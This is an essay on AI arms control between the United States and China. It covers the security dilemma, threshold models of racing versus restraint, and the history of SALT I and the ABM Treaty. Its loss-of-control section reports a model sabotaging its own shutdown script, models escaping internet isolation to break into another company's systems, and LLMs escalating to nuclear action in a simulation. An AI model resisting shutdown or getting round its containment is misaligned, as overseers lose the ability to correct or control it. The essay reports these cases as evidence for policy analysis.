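# Arms control on AI between rival states that fear different things

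## Arms control, AI and the question of a common threat

Arms control is agreed restraint between states that might one day fight each other. The best-known agreements are nuclear. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, capped their missiles and later gave up a whole class of them, while each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. People who worry about AI often treat these agreements as a model. Analysts have likened AI to fifty or more things, and nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. A familiar explanation of the nuclear agreements is that both sides feared the same catastrophe. If that is right, the prospects for agreements on AI depend on whether rival governments fear the same thing from it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

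The rivals that matter most are the United States and China. American companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts China second, about seven months behind. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired the same year without a successor.

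### What counts as arms control

The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They held that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control in this sense does not require friendship or even fewer weapons. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) had already described measures against surprise attack that would make both sides' retaliatory forces safer.

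The political scientist Robert Jervis observes that even hardened cold warriors could see some areas where the superpowers might negotiate. Schelling and Halperin went further and found a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis calls it the fundamental postulate of arms control that hostile states almost always share important military interests. He points out that some restraint survived even in the Second World War, when Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's forces.

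Later writers differ on what counts as arms control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it as agreements to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, but they also find successes without any formal agreement, such as the superpowers' restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) uses the term more strictly. It classifies the planned US-China dialogue and the incident channel, an agreed line for warning and questioning each other about a serious AI accident or attack, as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain anyone's research and include no enforcement.

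That distinction excludes the steps that suspicious governments are most likely to take first, and a line that helps prevent accidental war is clearly the kind of measure Schelling and Halperin had in mind. In the broad sense, which is more useful here, arms control is any agreed restraint between potential enemies on making, fielding or using weapons or military technology, including measures that only reduce the risk of accidental war.

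A government's signature on an arms control treaty is weak evidence of what it feared. It may have wanted to avoid a common disaster, or to bind its rival more tightly than itself, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements aimed at disarmament, at stability and at advantage, and finds that successful ones have usually served more than one of these aims. In the naval talks between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan, in their own favour.

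### The security dilemma

Governments that want only safety can still end up in an arms race, because steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

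Jervis uses two games to show how this works. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does best by exploiting the other. Translated into arms, with 1 as a state's favourite outcome and 4 as its worst, the preferences are:

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
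|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Neither holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state holds back | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, a state arms only because it fears the other will. If something removes that fear, such as inspections, both states get what they most want. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance changes nothing. The prospects for cooperation improve if the game goes on indefinitely, since each side would give up its freedom to cheat if the other did the same. An observer who sees two states arming cannot tell from that alone which game they are in.

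The participants may not know either. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and he concluded in favour of building.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian (2025) finds much the same pattern in AI: the United States restricts exports of critical technology to China in the name of national security, and China sees this as an attempt to hold it down. In *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a Global Times opinion article of October 2026, the director of a Fudan University institute describes the next step in the spiral, in which China responds by building up its own capacity and Washington may take that as a new threat.

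Both of these Chinese accounts put most of the blame on Washington. Some American analysts reject the diagnosis altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the two countries want incompatible world orders, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Jervis would not rule that out. He thinks British leaders in the 1930s, wary of needless spirals of hostility, mistook Hitler for an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

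### Four ways an AI system can do harm

The term "AI risk" covers dangers with different victims and different culprits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It has no separate chapter on military uses of AI, or on what one state might do to another with a large enough lead. Both matter a great deal for arms control, so a different division works better here.

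Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. Small examples exist. Dodge and Hochberg cite a contrived test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

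In deliberate misuse, the system works as designed and a person uses it to do harm. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) mentions terrorists who might use it for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons. The category is less clear when a government is responsible. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. This was misuse of Anthropic's product, but to Washington it was also an act by a rival state. An agreement against "misuse" would have to settle whether it covers such acts.

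Another danger is that armed forces may adopt AI systems that speed up decisions nobody should take quickly. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals in which American and Chinese experts imagine an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network and leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other had ordered an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which five language models played the leaders of nations. All five escalated at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. These were off-the-shelf models in a game, so the result is better evidence of a general tendency than of how any fielded system would behave.

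Another fear is dominance, in which a rival uses AI that works as intended to gain a lead that lets it dictate terms. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, for his part worries about a few major players monopolising the technology.

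Rival governments can fear each other's dominance equally without sharing a threat, since the outcome one fears may be the one the other hopes for. A runaway AI system, a terrorist's pathogen or an accidental war could hurt both. Concern about one danger also draws governments' attention away from others. A government that mainly fears falling behind will want to move fast, which leaves less time to find out whether a system will stay under control.

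### The claim under test

The strongest version of the pessimistic argument is that AI arms control will fail because Washington and Beijing have no shared fear comparable to the Cold War fear of nuclear war. American and Soviet leaders disagreed about nearly everything, but each believed that a nuclear war would ruin their own country, so a limit that made one less likely was worth having even with an enemy they thought dishonest. On this view, Washington worries most about being overtaken in AI, while Beijing worries most about political order at home and American containment. Neither thinks loss of control over AI is likely enough or near enough to outweigh those worries. Each government will therefore see any limit as helping its rival, and will either refuse it or sign and cheat.

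This argument combines claims from different writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. The Global Times article calls a shared understanding of the danger of human annihilation an important prerequisite of Cold War arms control, but it recommends cooperation. Chan writes that China has different worries about AI and that cooperation will be impossible until Americans understand them, but he also thinks common ground can be found.

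*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* acknowledges that the signers of nuclear treaties may have been more convinced of the danger than signers of an AI treaty would be. It answers that states willing to negotiate an AI treaty would probably share that conviction. This answer comes close to assuming what is in doubt, that states will become willing to negotiate.

Dodge and Hochberg reach the same pessimistic conclusion for different reasons. They expect China to join an agreement only for advantage and then cheat on it, they think verification (checking that the other side complies) is almost impossible for AI, and they regard Soviet compliance with nuclear treaties as extremely poor. On their account, a common fear would not make AI arms control work, because the problem is what the rivals want. This claim differs from the one about threat assessments, and the two should be judged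 separately.

On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even if that is correct, a government may not recognise its interest. Jervis says that wars can occur because states fail to "realize" the cooperation their interests entail, using the word to mean both understanding it and putting it into practice. The agreements a government signs depend on its threat perception, which is what it believes could harm it, how likely it thinks the harm is, and whom or what it blames.

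The pessimistic argument is probably weakest in its inference. Even if the nuclear rivals shared a fear and the AI rivals do not, the conclusion follows only if agreement is impossible without a shared fear. A few treaties signed by frightened governments cannot establish that, because they show at most that fear helped.

### What "shared" can mean

Much also depends on an ambiguous word. Two governments might share a view of an AI danger in any of these senses:

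1. They name the same danger and blame the same cause.
2. They give it about the same probability, over about the same period.
3. They rank it at about the same height among the other things they fear.
4. They want the same remedy.

States that agree in one sense may not agree in the next. They can use the same words for different dangers, even though naming a threat looks like the easiest kind of agreement. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control", a phrase an American safety researcher could have used. But when the head of China's main security agency warned of AI-led cyberattacks, Chan reports, he had adversaries in mind and pointed to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American official who gives the same warning may well be thinking of Chinese hackers.

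People who agree on what the threat is still disagree about how likely it is. Leading American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and their leaders think this process might soon run beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but according to Chan, with less computing power and slower progress, they believe a loss of control is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

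States can also rank the threats from AI differently. Chen's essay of September 2026 put the threat to social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the US government does think AI is risky, but that its first worry about China is technological competition. Jervis argues more generally that people who agree about the objective situation can still differ over how much they will sacrifice for more security. After the First World War, France was willing to sacrifice more than Britain to be safe from Germany.

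People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about the remedy. Dodge and Hochberg take the shutdown experiments seriously and write that it is "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced AI, but they recommend that the United States deny China the hardware and move as fast as it can. Using the same phrase does not guarantee agreement either. The Fudan scholar Tianjiao Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, for fear that they will otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

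Rival states have a shared threat assessment when their governments, not just their experts, agree on the danger and its cause and judge it similarly likely and important. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, reports in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that Chinese and American experts have kept up unofficial talks on loss of control and other risks, and that many of them have similar concerns. Their agreement may in time influence ministers, but neither government has yet made it policy.

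Rival states can agree on a remedy without agreeing on the threat. One government might want a channel for discussing AI incidents because it fears runaway systems, and the other because it fears being blamed for an attack it never ordered.

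## How a state's view of the danger decides whether it accepts limits

Before a government accepts a limit on AI, it has to weigh the danger of racing against what it hopes to win and what it fears losing. A small model can illustrate how these judgements combine. Its numbers are arbitrary and are not estimates for the United States or China.

### A threshold for restraint

Two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both race, a state wins a prize worth V with probability w. Otherwise its rival wins and the state loses D. The state also believes that if one or both sides race, there is a probability p of a shared catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and each side loses C. If both hold back, things stay as they are, which each state values at 0.

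If there were no danger of catastrophe, racing would be worth

G = wV − (1 − w)D

With the danger, it is worth (1 − p)G − pC. When G is positive, the state prefers mutual restraint if

p > G / (G + C)

When G is negative, the state expects to lose by racing and prefers mutual restraint at any p.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth −50 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If both sides race, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff if there is no catastrophe, G, is 55, so it prefers mutual restraint only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 5.2 percent. The follower has a 30 percent chance of winning and a G of −5, so it would prefer mutual restraint even if it thought the race was perfectly safe.

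A state that wants a deal may still break it, because it will probably win if it keeps racing in secret while its rival holds back. If the leader's chance of winning this way is 95 percent and the follower's is 90 percent, the same formula gives the level of risk below which each would cheat.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers mutual restraint to a race if p is | above 5.2% | at any level |
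| Would cheat on a rival that holds back if p is | below 8.5% | below 7.8% |

The severity of the catastrophe, C, matters as much as its probability. If C is 10,000, the leader's first threshold falls from 5.2 percent to about 0.5 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 3 percent would therefore refuse a deal if the feared catastrophe were a terrible accident, but want one if it were human extinction.

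This helps to explain why early formal work on AI races was so gloomy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as competition driving teams to skimp on safety, with detailed knowledge of a rival's progress making this worse. But in the 2016 model, the harm from a catastrophe cannot exceed the benefit of winning. If C is only 100 in the threshold model, the same as the prize, the leader refuses restraint until the risk reaches 35 percent.

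Later writers let C be much larger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler version of the threshold model in which a state that races alone is sure to win. An agreement then becomes feasible at a risk of 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

### Three zones

If both governments hold the same belief about the risk, there are three possibilities:

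1. Below 5.2 percent there is no deal, because the leader would rather race.
2. Between 5.2 and 8.5 percent a deal needs checking. Both states would be better off if both stopped, but at least one of them would gain by cheating.
3. Above 8.5 percent a deal keeps itself. Neither state wants to race as long as it expects the other to hold back.

In most of the middle zone the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above it they are in a Stag Hunt. They can move from the first to the second just by coming to see the race as more dangerous (a higher p), even if they are no friendlier. Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when each side gains less from exploiting the other and when failing to cooperate harms both sides more. A higher p reduces that gain and increases that harm.

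The same switch appears in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Two equal countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a coordination game of the Stag Hunt kind if it is less. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the gain is 16, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt when the shared loss c rises above 16.

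In the middle zone, a deal survives only if cheating is likely enough to be detected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out how likely detection has to be. Even in the top zone, each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back, because a state that holds back alone will probably lose. The greater a state thinks the risk is, the less confidence it needs. In the threshold model, a leader that puts the risk at 10 percent should hold back only if it is at least 83 percent sure that the follower will too. At a risk of 20 percent, it needs to be only 36 percent sure.

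Fudenberg and Koh (2026) come closest to the three zones in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, although they model firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g. Once the best system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, either racing or keeping pace with safety research can last.

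Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. When the risk is low, a joint slowdown fails however short the delay is. When the risk is intermediate, a slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can respond. When the risk is high, a slowdown can last however long the delay is, but the firms may still race.

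Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research favours restraint, because it lets firms grow quickly without outpacing that research. In the threshold model, better safety techniques can have the opposite effect. If they cut the believed risk from 9 percent to 4, the leading state would abandon a deal that had been self-enforcing, and the actual danger could rise from zero to 4 percent.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar effect in a model of two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between them, and a disaster costs both of them 1. They assume e is below 1, so losing is never as bad as disaster. In an example with low enmity, both states use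 their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can reasonably wait, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A modest safety improvement can therefore make cautious states reckless, though a large enough improvement still makes everyone safer.

### When the two governments disagree

If one government puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 1 percent, the result depends on which is ahead.

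If the leader puts the danger at 10 percent and the follower puts it at 1 percent, both governments would sign. The leader would keep the deal because it thinks the race is too dangerous. The follower would sign because it expects to lose a race, but it would cheat if it could, since racing alone is worth about 74 to it and complying is worth 0. The leader would therefore be wise to insist on checks.

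If the leader puts the danger at 1 percent, it values the race at about 44 and has no reason to stop, so there is no deal. The follower, which puts the danger at 10 percent, values the same race at about −105. It still races, because holding back alone would be worth −138.

Rival states do not need to agree on how dangerous AI is to make a deal, and agreement alone is not enough for one. Two governments that both put the risk at 1 percent will race. If the state ahead in AI puts the risk at 10 percent and its rival puts it at 50 percent, both are frightened enough to keep a deal, provided each trusts the other to keep it too. Disagreement hurts the chances of a deal most when the leading state sees less danger.

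This result goes beyond the two published models most like this one. Both Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues give the rivals identical views of the danger and name differing beliefs as a topic for later work. Abraham and colleagues still say that a "common shared assessment" of catastrophic risk could align American and Chinese incentives. That may be right, but their model shows only that two countries have reason to cooperate when both see a large enough risk. It cannot show whether sharing an assessment matters, because it assumes from the start that the countries share one.

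A state's beliefs affect whether it accepts limits, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. Governments may also be wrong about who is ahead. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, both will act as if they are ahead, and neither will accept restraint if the risk is below 5.2 percent. Better information would correct that mistake but might cause other problems. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close.

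### Fear of losing to the rival

In the threshold model, a government that dreads its rival's dominance can still prefer limits. Suppose both governments think losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe, so that D is also 1,000. Even the leader has a 30 percent chance of losing, so it prefers mutual restraint to racing at any level of catastrophic risk. It would cheat only if it put that risk below 4.3 percent, and the follower would not cheat at all.

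But being cheated is now also far worse. At a risk of 10 percent, the leader has to be 91 percent sure that the follower will hold back, up from 83 percent. So a government that fears domination may badly want a reliable deal but still refuse one if it isn't sure enough that its rival will comply.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a race model that treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. It describes this assumption as unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. The assumption probably makes restraint look too easy, since without it cheating could be more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

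In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also start from beliefs that usually lead people to favour racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a race would raise the risks of both great-power war and losing control. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the threshold model's terms, V and p rise together, so a bigger prize does not automatically make racing more attractive.

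A government that is certain its rival will race is in a much worse position. In the original example, if there is no catastrophe, the leader gets 55 by racing too and −35 by holding back, because holding back leaves it only a 10 percent chance of winning. A catastrophe is equally likely either way, so racing is better at any p. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Greater risk there widens the range of conditions in which players deploy early even though they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms and likewise finds that, if the market is large enough, they race for AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value.

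The development of the atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Stafford and colleagues recount that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in 1945, and the United States went ahead. It built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany was building one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI.

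All of this treats the rival's choice as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the security dilemma applies here too.

### What the model leaves out

The threshold model assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two, which is doubtful because a second racer adds a second chance of an accident and puts more pressure on the first to hurry. If the risk instead halves when only one side races, cheating is safer than the model assumes, and the leader would cheat on a deal unless it estimated the risk of a two-sided race at above 16.9 percent. The middle zone, where deals need checking, becomes more than three times as wide.

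Halving the risk also gives a frightened state a reason to stop alone. A follower that puts the risk of a two-sided race at 10 percent values that race at about −105, but values dropping out at −90, even if the leader carries on. In the example with the complacent leader, there would still be no deal, but only the leader would race, and the government that feared catastrophe more would lose. If the danger depends heavily enough on how many states race, holding back can become the best choice whatever the rival does, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes in the discussion below the essay.

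A more serious problem is that restraint may not be worth 0 to both sides, because a freeze preserves the leader's advantage. If the freeze is worth 20 to the leader and −20 to the follower, the leader accepts restraint at a risk above 3.3 percent instead of 5.2 percent. The follower, which previously wanted a deal at any level of risk, now wants one only above 1.5 percent. A follower that puts the risk at 1 percent would now refuse openly instead of signing and cheating.

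Roussel and colleagues get a more extreme version of this result. In their model, each state can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its systems as safe as possible. Even if both pause, one eventually wins, probably the front-runner. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the front-runner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. For that race, their formulas imply that the front-runner will pause whatever its rival does once it thinks losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until it thinks losing control is about 3.6 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these thresholds "Subversion", because a responsible front-runner gives a determined laggard a chance to overtake it.

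Other work also suggests that followers can be reckless. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is high and the laggard is not too far behind, it will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. With lower enmity or a weaker laggard, a close race is more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that falling behind led to less safe development. The threshold model's least secure result is therefore that the follower wants restraint unconditionally, which depends on the assumption that the follower would lose nothing from a freeze.

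A leading state might be able to compensate a lagging one for accepting limits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between the two states.

Governments are made up of people with different interests, and few governments have a number for p. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents and parties also compete with each other every four years, which can reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Leaders may have personal stakes too. One commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That leader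 would then have more to gain from it than the country would.

Experts do not give governments a clear number either. Roussel and colleagues report that typical forecasts of the risk of human extinction from AI are around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of surveyed researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes roughly that bad. With the illustrative numbers used here, those estimates fall on both sides of every threshold, so officials could cite respectable experts whether they wanted to race or to sign a treaty.

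## What the nuclear rivals agreed about and what they did not

American and Soviet leaders both feared nuclear war, but it is much less clear that they agreed on what would cause one or which weapons made it likely.

### The first-strike problem

Schelling and Halperin argued in 1961 that weapons themselves could cause a war that neither side wanted. A missile attack could destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force before it left the ground, so if war seemed certain, striking first would bring a huge advantage. They expected both sides to keep their forces ready to strike first or to be "a close second" (Cameron 2025, *Negotiating Primacy*). In a crisis, each might then attack only because it expected the other to.

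Their remedy was to make retaliation certain. If each side's weapons could survive an attack and still devastate the attacker, neither would gain by striking first, and a government that saw something alarming on its radar could wait before responding. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability. It is supposed to produce strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons.

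The theory counts some innocent-sounding weapons as dangerous, including missile defences. A country that faces 1,000 enemy warheads gets little from a defence that can stop 50 of them. But if it strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 60 warheads to fire back, the same defence can stop most of them. A poor defence is therefore much more valuable to a country that attacks first.

Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, cause a similar problem. The United States first deployed such warheads, known as MIRVs, in 1970. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must use 200 missiles to destroy 100, but if every missile carries ten, it needs only 20.

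### How the argument reached Moscow

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a shared understanding helped create nuclear arms control. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so their leaders relied on theory to judge what one would be like. A network of American strategists and scientists supplied that theory. In Adler's account, the US government based its negotiating position on the network's ideas, which spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defences.

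The ideas could spread through meetings between the two sides. Scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash conferences, where two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race in early 1964. A smaller Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. But Adler cites RAND Corporation analysts who found in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in this technical approach to arms control.

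The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was no easier to persuade. In February 1967 British ministers asked him in London to consider a halt to missile defences. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other to build more offensive weapons, but he still rejected a halt. He said he was astounded by a philosophy of killing people "in the cheapest possible way", and that mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences.

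President Lyndon Johnson tried again that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and brought his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Over lunch McNamara explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the American record, Kosygin answered that the real source of tension was offensive weapons, which both sides had developed "beyond reason". He would discuss defences only together with offensive weapons. McNamara replied that he had meant both, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kosygin still complaining later in the summit that the Americans wanted to talk only about defensive systems.

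Kosygin already understood McNamara's argument when he heard it from him. He thought the danger came from the missiles that would kill people, and a clearer explanation of McNamara's theory would probably not have resolved that disagreement.

By 1969, however, Moscow was ready to limit defences, and there are two explanations for the change. A secret memorandum of August 1967 in the National Security Archive gives some support to Adler's explanation. A Soviet diplomat told its author how hard it was to argue with opponents of an agreement. The author took these opponents to be the Soviet military and inferred that there had been a long debate in Moscow. The diplomat also thought that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited McNamara, whose argument he had found much more convincing in private.

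Soviet engineers gave their leaders a different reason to limit missile defences. *Negotiating Primacy* recounts that by October 1967 a Soviet scientific committee had decided that Avrora, a planned national missile defence, would not work and had ended the project. After the first round of arms talks in November 1969, Moscow concluded that it had no current prospect of building a large-scale defence. A government in that position would want to stop its rival's defences whether or not it accepted Schelling's argument. Adler lists other Soviet motives, including the American lead in technology, the wish to make parity official and the hope of saving money for civilian uses.

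Soviet specialists may also have reached part of the theory by themselves, by thinking about the same missiles as American engineers, so American persuasion may explain less of the agreement than it seems to. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a missile research institute, recalled telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter an attack. His institute was worried about protecting Soviet silos from American MIRVs.

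Interviews with people who served Soviet leaders provide evidence that those leaders feared nuclear war itself. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, collects testimony from senior Soviet officers and officials. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares such testimony with what American analysts believed at the time.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) includes a general's account of a 1972 exercise. Kremlin leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When Brezhnev had to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. This is one man's recollection from many years later, and a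 veteran of the losing side might want to make his leaders look peaceable. If the story is true, Brezhnev dreaded the war as much as any American did, but he could still have disagreed with Washington about how to prevent it.

### The exchange of 1972

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the American and Soviet governments were mainly worried about different weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its long-range missile force. President Richard Nixon feared that this would leave no one believing American promises to defend Western Europe. Shortly before signing the agreements, he reflected that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. Moscow worried most about American missile defences, which were technologically more advanced than its own.

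Nixon wanted Congress to fund a missile defence to give him something to bargain with. The talks stalled anyway. The Soviets wanted a treaty on missile defences, but they also asked for concessions on offensive forces that the United States would not make. The two sides broke the deadlock on 20 May 1971 by agreeing to sign a treaty on defences and, with it, accept "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

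The result, a year later, was SALT I. It consisted of the permanent ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two defensive sites, and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,620 land-based launchers and the United States with about 1,050. Each side could also have several hundred launchers on submarines. If they dismantled older launchers, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 on submarines and the United States up to 710.

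Moscow therefore had less to fear from American defences, and Washington had stopped the growth in Soviet launchers. Neither had to accept the other's account of the danger. Their shared fear of nuclear war probably still helped, because a government that expected to survive such a war would have been less willing to leave its cities undefended.

Even within the US government, officials had different reasons for signing. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer describes two factions that came to support the same limits. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency, thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually make the US system far better than the Soviet one, and wanted to build a dozen sites.

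In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 over funding the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites in the near future, so they tried to hold the Soviets to the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits for both sides, and the Soviets immediately accepted them in principle.

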